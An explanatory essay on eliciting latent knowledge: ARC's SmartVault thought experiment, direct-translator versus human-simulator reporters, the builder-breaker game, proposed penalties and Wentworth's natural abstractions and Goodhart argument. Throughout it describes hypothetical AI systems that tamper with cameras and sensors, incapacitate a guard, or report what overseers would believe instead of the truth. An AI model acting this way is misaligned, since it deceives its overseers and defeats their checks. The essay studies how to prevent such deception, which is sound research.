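# Whether eliciting latent knowledge reduces to identifying natural abstractions

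## What are eliciting latent knowledge and natural abstractions?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine-learning model to report what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and illustrated it with an imaginary security system. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, with Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

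A natural abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that keeps the information relevant to many other, distant parts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, thinks that many different minds, human and artificial, settle on largely the same summaries. If so, a mathematical account of those summaries might let people find familiar concepts inside a trained model and read what the model has inferred about them. ELK would then be one application of Wentworth's project. Christiano and colleagues instead looked for training methods that yield honest answers, without waiting for a definition of concepts or knowledge.

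### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that uses many sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work out how to combine the actuators to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them.

The central part of that system is the predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People look at forecasts and rate how good the outcome appears, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches many action sequences and picks one whose forecast footage rates well.

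Under this arrangement, people only have to understand the footage, not the plan. This makes the system powerful but also dangerous. A plan that stops the thief produces footage of a diamond on a pedestal, but so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or one that ends with the camera facing a screen that shows a diamond. Nothing in this arrangement makes the planner choose the first plan over the other two.

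More cameras would help somewhat. Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors but don't rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool them all. A guard who walks in to look is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. Christiano and colleagues also dislike that people would have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

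ARC's alternative is to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If it correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond because a screen will be in the way, something in its computation must reflect the screen. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. An honest "no" would let the owner reject the plan without knowing how the trick worked. ARC limits the goal to "straightforward" questions like this one, which have an unambiguous right answer that the model knows. This restricted problem is called narrow elicitation.

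### Two reporters with the same score

ARC adds a component called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. Training the reporter is difficult because people cannot correctly label the cases that matter most, where the footage is misleading.

People can label easier episodes. Christiano and colleagues imagine a weak AI operating the vault, whose behavior people can fully understand from the footage and its actions, and whose tampering would be obvious. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter is trained to match their answers. The researchers hope it will then also answer correctly in harder cases.

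To see how that hope could fail, suppose the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities attached. Training could then produce either of two very different reporters.

The desired reporter is the direct translator, which maps the predictor's internal variables onto human concepts and uses them to answer questions. For example, the human network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The direct translator would search these points for the diamond and set the human variable to match.

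The unwanted one is the human simulator, which works out what a human would believe after seeing the early footage, the actions and the forecast footage, and gives that as its answer. It ignores the rest of the predictor's variables.

| Case | In the training set? | Is the diamond in the room? | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
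| Clumsy theft in plain view | Yes | No | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| Theft behind a flawless screen | No | No | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

Training scores a reporter R with a loss, a total of penalties for answers that differ from the human labels:

L(R) = Σᵢ ℓ(R(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training question together with its episode, yᵢ is the label, and the loss ℓ is zero when the reporter's answer matches the label. Write b(x) for what a person would believe and t(x) for the truth as the predictor represents it. The human simulator outputs b(x) and the direct translator outputs t(x). People wrote the labels, so yᵢ = b(xᵢ). On episodes that people and the predictor both get right, b(xᵢ) = t(xᵢ), so both reporters match every label and have zero loss. When a label is wrong, the loss favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake, over the direct translator, which is penalised for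 answering correctly.

Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the honest reporter. That uncertainty is enough for them to reject the method, because they want a worst-case solution, one that succeeds however the trained model works internally. They search for one with a builder-breaker game, in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other describes a possible world where it fails. They concede that real networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but doubt that this makes honesty easier to train. The two reporters score equally wherever the labels are correct human judgements, whether or not the model is a Bayes net.

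### Ontologies and pointers

Translation is simple in the example of the loop over points in space, but the general case needs some vocabulary. A latent variable is a quantity in a model of the world that is inferred from observations and never observed directly. Wentworth (2020) explains in *The Pointers Problem* that most of what people think about is latent. People infer trees, rocks and cars from the light that reaches their eyes. Even a perfect reasoner could not recover the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

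An ontology is the set of concepts or variables that a person or model uses to describe the world. Two models can predict the same footage equally well but have quite different ontologies. Ontology identification means finding the correspondence between an AI's world model and a human's. When ARC announced its work, it named learning this mapping as the core difficulty.

The mismatch could take several forms. A model might represent atoms where people think of solid objects and fluids. It might use principles about how ideas spread to predict how a society will change, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a mismatch that nobody could describe so simply. They pointed to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures and computations but not many others, and thought that more capable models might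 become harder to understand.

They also treat ontology identification as only part of ELK. They use the term only for the case where the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model and the task is to match that model to the human one. A real predictor might also contain learned optimisation, meaning its own search or learning processes that arose during training. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. If it is 5%, a complete theory of how two sets of concepts correspond would leave most of ELK unsolved.

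Wentworth arrived at the same mapping by thinking about human values. People want strangers to be happy, not just to appear happy. But "the stranger's happiness" is a latent variable in someone's model of the world, and an AI needs to know what that variable refers to before it can act on the wish. The pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model, and what "correspond" means. A latent variable may also correspond to nothing, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts.

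Christiano and colleagues call the pointers problem "essentially equivalent to ontology identification". Both problems do involve mapping human concepts onto an AI's model of the world, but Wentworth asks more of that mapping than ARC does. He wants an account of the correspondence that is reliable enough to specify human values. ARC would accept correct answers in clear cases, such as whether a diamond is missing, and sets aside concepts like ghosts that may not match anything real.

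### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's reason to expect two ontologies to line up is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds, human and artificial, converge on largely the same abstractions. He explained it with a water bottle in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview with the researcher Daniel Filan. The bottle contains around 10²³ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. These numbers are the natural abstraction. Someone who wants to pick the bottle up needs them and can ignore the jostling of the particles, which also matters little to nearly everything else in the room.

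The natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims. Many kinds of agents produced by selection processes such as evolution or training will end up with roughly the same abstractions. Those abstractions are mostly the ones humans use. They consist mostly of information that stays relevant at a distance, while other details wash out. The hypothesis allows for exceptions, such as the concept of ghosts. Wentworth's slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, likewise refer to most human concepts, not all of them.

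*Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of the agenda, separates the convergence claim from Wentworth's mathematical description of what minds converge on. The separation is useful because minds might well share concepts that his mathematics fails to pick out. A researcher who wanted to compute a predictor's concepts would then have no working tool, even though the convergence claim was true.

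One of Wentworth's arguments for the natural abstraction hypothesis is based on how babies learn words. A baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. The baby must therefore start with a strong bias about which groupings deserve a word. Natural abstractions would explain this bias, because apples would be a distinct category in the world itself. The count establishes that the bias exists, but it is weaker evidence of where the bias comes from. If it comes from the human brain, which all babies share, a neural network might not have it.

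The hypothesis would help ELK greatly if true. A predictor with its own variable for the diamond, close to the human one, would need only a short translation, and somebody might find the variable by inspection. Wentworth told Filan that he would expect to find natural abstractions inside neural networks, given the right mathematics and the knowledge of how to use it. Christiano and colleagues thought this possible, but they also thought it possible that some of a model's computation has no short explanation. A worst-case method has to handle that possibility too.

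### What "reduces to" could mean

Researchers in each line of work have written about the other. Christiano and colleagues discussed the pointers problem as related work, and Wentworth used ARC's diamond example to sketch what his framework might offer. ARC announced its report on 14 December 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site, and took comments there and on the AI Alignment Forum. It offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies and, in a separate post, restated several other researchers' proposals with one or two counterexamples to each. Wentworth later worked with David Lorell on natural latents, the formal version of natural abstractions. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists their joint work and estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the agenda.

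Someone who says that ELK reduces to identifying natural abstractions may mean that finding a predictor's natural abstractions would be sufficient to solve ELK, because one could then read the value of the diamond variable. But the predictor might also contain a variable for what people believe about the diamond, and picking that one by mistake would result in the human simulator again. It is therefore unclear whether finding the natural abstractions would be enough.

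The claim may instead be that ELK cannot be solved without natural abstractions. *The Pointers Problem* comes close to this. In it, Wentworth calls solving the pointers problem "a necessary step" for an AI to learn human values, and even for saying what learning them would mean. However, learning values requires more than answering plain questions about diamonds, and natural abstractions are only one account of how concepts correspond. Christiano and colleagues write that they have no formal definition of knowledge and can do useful work without one. Training an honest reporter without defining the model's concepts would count against the claim that ELK requires natural abstractions.

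A more modest reading is that abstraction is the best place to start, whatever else ELK turns out to need. This could be true even if understanding abstraction were neither sufficient nor necessary for solving ELK. Wentworth told Filan that "at least some understanding of abstraction first will get us there much faster". By "there" he meant a definition of agency, so applying the remark to ELK stretches it a little. Christiano and colleagues made the opposite bet, that problems such as defining honesty are much harder to solve before a concrete situation calls for a solution. Judging a claim about speed requires checking where each side expected progress and what came of it.

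## How does ARC search for an honest reporter without defining knowledge?

Christiano and colleagues don't define honesty or knowledge, so they use the builder-breaker game to tell promising training methods from hopeless ones. They play it on paper, without training any models.

### The builder-breaker game

Christiano and colleagues divide a round of the game into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter on episodes that people can label with confidence.
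2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a possible world in which the strategy might fail. In the opening round, the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to find in that world, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead, here the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's world is implausible, by asking for more detail and looking for contradictions.

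If the builder wins that argument, the breaker has to find a new test case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. The game could end with a strategy that nobody can break, which would then be ready for experiments. It could also end with a test case where every strategy anyone can think of fails, which would make ELK look impossible. Both players may leave details vague, provided they could fill them in if challenged.

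To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows better. An odd or evasive answer from the reporter is not enough. A model understands the question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. The answer is unambiguously wrong if it concerns something concrete and the situation is a central example, such as a diamond that has left the building. The best evidence that a model knows better is a correct forecast of an event's visible consequences alongside a denial that the event happened. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake meets all three conditions if the reporter still answers that the diamond is in the room.

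A single counterexample rules a strategy out, however unlikely the world it describes. Christiano and colleagues defend this strict standard mainly on the grounds that AI might improve quickly. A method that works only because AI systems cannot outsmart people could fail soon after they can, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. The researchers also think the standard may be easier to work with, because they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment, and can study failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to exhibit. The drawback is that the game does not show how likely a strategy is to fail, since a far-fetched counterexample counts as much as an obvious flaw.

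### Judging what a model knows

The formal statement of ELK starts from an ordinary model with an architecture, a loss and a training procedure. A solution must supply a modified model that can also answer questions, takes about as much compute to train and run, and does the original task about as well. The modified model must never give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer A′. Showing that a model violates this condition seems to require a definition of knowing.

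Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of that one word and do not expect to have one until somebody solves ELK. Until then, human judgement decides. To guide it, they list features that together strongly suggest that a model knew the better answer. Suppose the reporter says that the diamond is in the room when it is not. The features would then be roughly these:

- The question is plainly about something in the world, the diamond's whereabouts, and "yes" and "no" are very different answers.
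- The diamond's whereabouts have visible effects that people roughly understand. The model can predict how people talk about them, and it would answer correctly where people could tell.
- The whereabouts matter to the model's own task, because the best forecast would change if the diamond were somewhere else.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the diamond, and this tracking helps to cause the model's good forecasts.
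- In this particular episode, the same feature leads to forecasts that fit a world without the diamond much better than a world with it.

The criteria set a high bar for counterexamples without defining knowledge. A model might know something without meeting them, and a breaker might find a case that meets them all even though, intuitively, the model knew nothing. The players would then have to debate that case. A training method that fails in a case that meets the criteria is inadequate on almost any account of knowledge. But a method that works in every clear case could still fail in cases where nobody can agree on what the model knew.

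Narrow elicitation avoids many of these disputes because it leaves out questions without a clear answer. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks it whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. The AI may have no variable for the chair, and philosophers could argue about what makes it the same chair. But people have a simple explanation for why it looks the same: nothing has happened to it. If someone has replaced it with a carefully matched copy, that explanation is false. Narrow elicitation requires only that the AI's answers distinguish a chair that was left alone from one that was replaced.

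Flu is a harder case if people think it comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. Christiano and colleagues would not accept a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample, because the human theory is too poor to make the right answer clear. They think narrow elicitation may still be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. People who know that they are alive, healthy and looking at real footage can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves. Narrow elicitation would miss subtler harm, such as an advertisement chosen because it will lead the viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The researchers hope to deal with such manipulation separately.

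### Looking for better training data

The training labels record what people believed, so an obvious remedy is to find labels that are right even where an ordinary viewer would be wrong.

A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the episodes. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws, each of which a person could find by looking for it. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. A viewer who happens to check for flaws 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewer will mislabel the episode, so training on the operator's labels favors the direct translator.

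The breaker responds with a human simulator that still uses human concepts but does the best inference it can with them, so it checks for all hundred flaws and finds number 9. In training, it errs only when the predictor has missed the tampering, and then the direct translator errs too, so the two reporters again perform equally well. Their answers differ only later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that is missing entirely from the human model.

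The builder could try to give people that missing knowledge. AI assistants might help them run experiments and learn new science until they understand whatever the predictor understands. Proposals for keeping such assistants safe, including debate and iterated amplification, break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that all of this works, but still object that it may be too inefficient. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, and it may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than anything resembling science could. A future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.

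Christiano and colleagues want a competitive solution, one that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the predictor. Within that limit, people may never understand the world as well as the predictor does. A bad reporter that reasons with the best concepts people had acquired would then match all their labels.

Imitative generalisation is a more speculative proposal that would let people benefit from gradient descent directly. It searches over possible changes to the human Bayes net, learns what forecasts a person would make after adopting each change, and selects the change that gives the best forecasts. People could then use the improved net to label episodes. However, the best net might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could use it to label only the footage.

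So the search for better data ends with the problem of ontology identification. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for diamonds, this last counterexample describes a world unlike ours, but it is still valid in the builder-breaker game.

Christiano and colleagues still see some hope. They compare the problem to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code, but might need only a few years to find familiar objects in it, since the right correspondence could be obvious once someone saw it. However, they want a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence in any net, and they do not have one.

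### Penalising the human simulator

Where the data cannot separate the two reporters, the builder can penalise features of the reporters themselves. A penalty of this sort is called a regulariser, and training then minimises a sum:

total(R) = L(R) + λ·C(R)

L(R) is the loss on the human labels, as before. C(R) measures the unwanted feature, and the positive number λ sets how much that feature counts. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have L(R) = 0, so the one with the smaller C(R) has the lower total loss whatever the value of λ.

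The simplest choice for C(R) is the reporter's complexity, measured by the length of its description. A human simulator has to include a whole model of how people see the world and a procedure for reasoning with it. A direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, so it is shorter when the predictor is small. But the translator can get longer as the predictor's description of the world becomes larger and less like the human one, while the simulator's length depends only on the human model.

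To illustrate the problem, suppose the human simulator takes 1 billion bits to describe and the direct translator takes 0.1% as many bits as the predictor.

| Predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter that the penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion bits | 10 million bits | 1 billion bits | Direct translator |
| 100 billion bits | 100 million bits | 1 billion bits | Direct translator |
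| 1 trillion bits | 1 billion bits | 1 billion bits | Neither |
| 10 trillion bits | 10 billion bits | 1 billion bits | Human simulator |

For a predictor of P bits, the two lengths are equal when 0.001 × P = 10⁹, so the crossing point is P = 10¹². Beyond it, the penalty selects the wrong reporter, and raising λ increases that reporter's advantage. The builder could train a separate reporter for each topic, such as the location of diamonds, which would shorten the translator and raise the crossing point. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit on how complicated even that narrow translation could become.

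Mistaken labels make the problem appear sooner. If they add a loss of E to the direct translator's score, the direct translator wins only when E is less than λ times the difference in length between the two reporters. That leaves a comfortable margin in the first row of the table and none in the third.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the translator's growth with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few fixed rules. In their version, the predictor tracks individual cells. People see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human model only has to describe how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. If the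 objects are large enough, the human simulator is shorter than the direct translator.

The direct translator may need less computation time than a human simulator, which has to reason through the human model to answer even one question. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. Translation may also become slow, since in a predictor with 10¹³ variables almost any answer might require reading a great many of them. But a simulator that tries to infer as much as possible also has more work to do on harder problems, so the translator could keep a lasting advantage.

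The breaker's case depends on the simulator being able to answer the training questions with a fixed amount of computation. Harder questions do not necessarily help, because both reporters could fail on some of them, such as a question that requires decrypting a message. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the footage but take little computation for a reporter that can look up what happened. Christiano and colleagues did not find a way to build such a dataset, but they could not rule one out, and they considered this counterexample much less damaging than the earlier ones.

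**Downstream variables.** A predictor that simulates events in order computes the theft before the final footage. Suppose a thief puts up a screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator needs the rest of the footage, because the rip determines whether a viewer will realise what happened. The builder can therefore penalise each reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads.

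The breaker then imagines a robber who rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and who will then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, viewers will think the diamond is safe whether or not the robber steals it. A bad reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. In this case it stops early and answers "yes" without working out whether the diamond will be stolen.

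The builder can penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, because a human simulator would work with more of them than a direct translator would. A direct translator might check for the diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that would be meaningless in a different predictor. The human simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with almost any predictor that represents footage the same way.

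A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the one predictor it has to work with and producing gibberish when attached to any other. Storing that description makes the reporter much more complex only if the predictor is complicated. A predictor based on the Game of Life has an enormous number of cells but very short rules, so describing it adds little complexity.

**Inconsistency.** The builder can also compare a reporter's answers across many episodes. Suppose that, when the AI's plan includes some innocent-looking step X, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and an independent 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. The diamond will then look safe about half the time. People do not understand X and consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the human simulator attributes half of these cases to each. Over all episodes, it reports tampering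 about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time, but almost never both. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of episodes. The direct translator reports them as independent, so the builder can penalise the strange correlation.

To escape detection, a bad reporter would have to disguise such correlations, which would require knowing where the human model's forecasts go wrong. Finding this out by running the full predictor on many inputs would take a lot of computation. But if the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might expose the same errors with a trivial amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues do not consider this argument conclusive, and they think some consistency check might still make honest translation the option that requires the least computation.

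None of these penalties worked in the game, but trying them changed how the researchers saw the problem. They had first thought the hard part was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator. Afterwards they were no longer sure whether they faced one fundamental obstacle or a series of technical ones.

Christiano and colleagues also say that if someone gave them a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter mentioned tampering. A reporter that imitates human belief will usually fail by giving false reassurance, so a single alarm deserves attention. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. They also expect that the whole approach would almost certainly fail for large models that run their own learned optimisation.

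A penalty that worked would also be useful for interpretability. Researchers who study the internal computation of neural networks have to decide which of several interpretations of a network is correct. Christiano and colleagues argue that the checks needed for this are essentially regularisers, and that a complete set of them could serve either as a loss function or as a recipe for automated interpretability. The two routes to ELK may therefore be less separate than they appear, because a rule that reliably selects the honest reporter would contain much of what a definition of "diamond" inside that model is meant to provide.

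### Proposals from outside

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its January and February 2022 prizes. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, well below the advertised maximum of $50,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the entries received before 14 January, which were 30 distinct proposals from 25 people. Eight of those people shared $70,000.

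Christiano wrote the Alignment Research Center's separate post of counterexamples, which responds to proposals from four other researchers. Several of those proposals depend on gathering more evidence. For instance, developers could install extra sensors that the predictor never has to forecast and show the readings only to the people writing the labels. Christiano worried that the reporter would learn to predict those readings too, and then answer as a person who had seen them would. The objection is weaker if developers can keep all trace of the extra sensors out of the training data, but a capable model might still infer that the sensors exist from the developers' past behavior.

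Another suggestion was to train a model to predict what any sensor would have shown, given a description of the sensor, so that people could consult thousands of imaginary cameras. But every training example comes from a sensor that somebody built, so a model that understands the world well may treat the description of a non-existent sensor as evidence that something odd has happened to the dataset. Even perfect predictions might not help, because the AI could have filled the room with tiny machines that imitate the original objects. Breaking an egg would then still produce the right sound and a yolk.

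The remaining hope was that covert tampering would resemble tampering that people can see. A slightly different sequence of actions might leave a visibly impossible picture on the camera, which would reveal the method. Christiano imagined an AI that first installs a device that will cut the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any of those actions would prevent the tampering altogether, so there would be no visible version to compare. He claimed only that such failures are possible and did not estimate how likely they are.

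### Does the missing definition matter?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought that a definition of knowledge might do more than settle difficult cases. In a post about the computational complexity of ELK, he considered several ways to define it. On the most generous, a predictor knows everything that one could infer from its internal activity. But then, if it knows how someone has set up a row of dominoes, the reporter has to know how they will fall. A stricter version limits the effort involved. A predictor has "L-knowledge" of a fact if some program can work the fact out from a record of the predictor's computation, subject to this condition:

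K + log T < L

K is the program's length, T is its running time, and L is the chosen limit. The program may decline to answer, but any answer it gives must be right. The limit is meant to distinguish owning a manual for an algorithm from owning an encrypted copy of the manual. Demski acknowledged that some real knowledge might not qualify as L-knowledge.

Christiano answered in the comments with his own informal criterion, that a model knows the value of X when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss. He conceded that this was not well defined, called it the main way in which ELK is not well defined, and said he would love to fix it. But he didn't think this was urgent, because the existing counterexamples obviously involved models that knew better, and he expected that any progress that made borderline cases important would also resolve most of the ambiguity. He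 was more cautious about arguments that ELK is impossible, since these often rely on cases where it is unclear whether the model knows.

Demski replied that a solution might follow fairly easily from a proposed definition, and that he was looking for a solution of this kind. He was not necessarily trying to settle the borderline cases, which an imperfect definition could leave open. Christiano agreed that this was possible and a good reason to try to clarify what knowledge is. By the end they disagreed more about whether to begin with a definition than about whether one would be valuable.

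Another part of the exchange gives Demski's position some support. He asked why the direct translator could not be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor, which would make it very hard for any training method to find. Christiano explained that the translator could grow without limit as the predictor grows while staying at, say, 0.1% of its complexity. He also saw some hope of a general bound: if a predictor knows only what it uses to lower its loss, the translator may need to be no more complex than the predictor plus a term that depends on the human model. That bound would not follow under the more generous definition, which includes the falling dominoes. The choice of definition therefore matters beyond borderline cases, because it affects whether an honest reporter is feasible to find at all.

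Under Christiano's criterion, a predictor could also know that a screen will fill the camera's view without knowing whether the diamond is still there, because once it has worked out that the screen will block the view, it may gain nothing by tracking what happens behind it. The SmartVault's owner could accept that, since a truthful answer about the screen is reason enough to reject the plan. But "Where is the diamond?" is among the plainest questions in narrow elicitation, and whether the reporter has to answer it would still depend on what counts as knowledge.

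## Why do some researchers want exact definitions first?

Wentworth thinks researchers should define concepts such as "goal" and "abstraction" mathematically before relying on them. He gave his reasons in a 2022 essay, *Why Agent Foundations?*, written for newcomers who wonder why AI safety researchers work on questions that sound like philosophy. He thought the essay mostly failed because it gives the abstract reasons without retracing how researchers come to believe them. Its argument is still explicit enough to apply to ELK.

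### Goodhart's law

Wentworth begins with a deliberately naive plan in which people label plans or outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones. The first problem he sees is that people will sometimes label a bad outcome as good, so the AI will learn to produce outcomes that look good. The second is that even if every label is right, the AI may learn to pursue something that only coincides with "good" during training. For example, evolution selected humans for reproducing, but humans use condoms.

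Neither problem is serious while nobody is optimising very hard, because most things that look good in daily life are good. Both become serious when a powerful system searches for whatever scores best. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy, or stand-in measure, stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. It made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight.

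Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure fails eventually. His counterexample is a device that leaks its internal signals by radio. Its engineers ensure that the emission has zero correlation with those signals, but an eavesdropper still recovers information using fourth-order statistics, which involve products of four readings.

Two variables can have zero correlation and still be dependent. For a smaller example, suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio emission is Y = X².

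| Internal signal X | Emission Y | Product XY |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average: 0 | Average: 2/3 | Average: 0 |

The correlation is zero when the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. Here both sides are zero, so X and Y are uncorrelated. But an eavesdropper who measures Y can still tell whether X is 0, since X is 0 when Y = 0 and nonzero when Y = 1.

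Mutual information would have caught this. It measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whatever form the relationship takes:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum is over all pairs of values, and p gives their probabilities. In this example, the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to specify X. It is zero only when the two quantities are independent, in which case no statistic computed from the emission gives any information about the signal. Wentworth calls such a formulation a "true name", meaning a mathematical definition that still captures the intended concept under strong optimisation.

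As one commenter pointed out, the engineers would still have to apply mutual information to the right variables. Suppose the secret key is a random bit K, the device's electricity use reveals another random bit P, and the radio emits 1 if K and P differ and 0 if they match. Neither the radio emission nor the electricity use alone has any mutual information with the key, but anyone who measures both can work out the key. The engineers needed zero mutual information between the key and everything the eavesdropper could observe, taken together.

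Wentworth originally called a true name a sufficiently "precise" formulation. Another commenter objected that true names are useful because they are general, and that precision might even be the opposite of that. Zero correlation, for example, is perfectly precise. Wentworth changed the word to "robust", so exactness alone is not what he is looking for. He also agreed that robustness to optimisation might be a sufficient condition for a true name without being a full definition of one.

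### Generalisation, not approximation

Another objection was that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. If two people each toss a fair coin three times and both get heads, heads, tails, their results will appear related even though the coins are independent. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation, so a proxy is fine if its error is small everywhere.

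To see why, let u(x) be the true value of a plan x and v(x) its proxy score, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e. Let a be the plan with the highest proxy score and b the plan that is really best. Then:

u(a) ≥ v(a) − e ≥ v(b) − e ≥ u(b) − 2e

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no plan has a higher proxy score than a. Choosing by the proxy therefore loses at most 2e, however thorough the search.

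Here are some made-up scores for plans that the SmartVault might consider:

| Plan | True value | Proxy score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors and call a guard | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| Lock the doors | 73 | 77 | +4 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Put a screen in front of the camera | 0 | 99 | +99 |

If the planner considers only the first three plans, e is 4. The planner locks the doors without calling a guard and loses 7 points, within the bound of 8. Once it also considers the screen, e rises to 99. The planner then chooses the screen and loses all 80 points, and the bound, now 198, is too large to rule out that loss.

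Testing the proxy on typical plans could easily miss this. The average error across one screen plan and 1,000 familiar plans with errors of at most 4 would be at most about 4.1. Training usually minimises this kind of average, but a planner looks for the plan with the highest score. A more powerful planner is dangerous because it can find the unfamiliar plans, not because it does any extra harm among the familiar ones.

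### What the argument implies for ELK

A reporter fitted to human labels is a proxy of this kind. If training produces the human simulator, its error is zero on correctly labelled episodes but as large as possible when a flawless screen hides a theft.

Wentworth thinks researchers should first define "diamond" in terms of the predictor's own variables. They would need a condition that picks out the right variables, and a reason to expect those variables to keep tracking the diamond under plans that nobody has labelled. To establish that a definition is a true name, they would have to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept. For instance, a variable for the diamond's location should change when a thief takes the diamond, but not when somebody alters only the picture. Natural latents are his candidate for the general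 form of the condition that picks out the right variables.

Wentworth wants to avoid defining every object separately, so he would accept a "pointer", something that generates the right definition automatically. For example, competition and reputation lead manufacturers to make useful nails without anyone having to write down everything that makes a nail useful, and economists can describe mathematically when this works. For ELK, a pointer would be a general rule that takes a human concept and a predictor and returns the matching variables.

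In a reply under the essay, Wentworth illustrates the pointers problem with a researcher who tries to write a program in which Alice and Bob both want an apple. The researcher soon has to explain what connects the variables in Alice's and Bob's heads to an actual apple. Wentworth also expects definitions of related concepts to support one another, just as the law relating force, mass and acceleration gives physicists confidence in all three.

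Wentworth grants that people sometimes succeed without exact definitions. Markets produced good nails before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. The one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key used only once, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often disastrously. An AI's failures may look fine at first, and without a true name developers might not notice them until too late. Wentworth also thinks accidental success is unlikely, but he leaves most of his evidence for another post. His argument therefore gives more support to the claim that developers need exact definitions to know a reporter is honest than to the claim that they need them to train an honest one.

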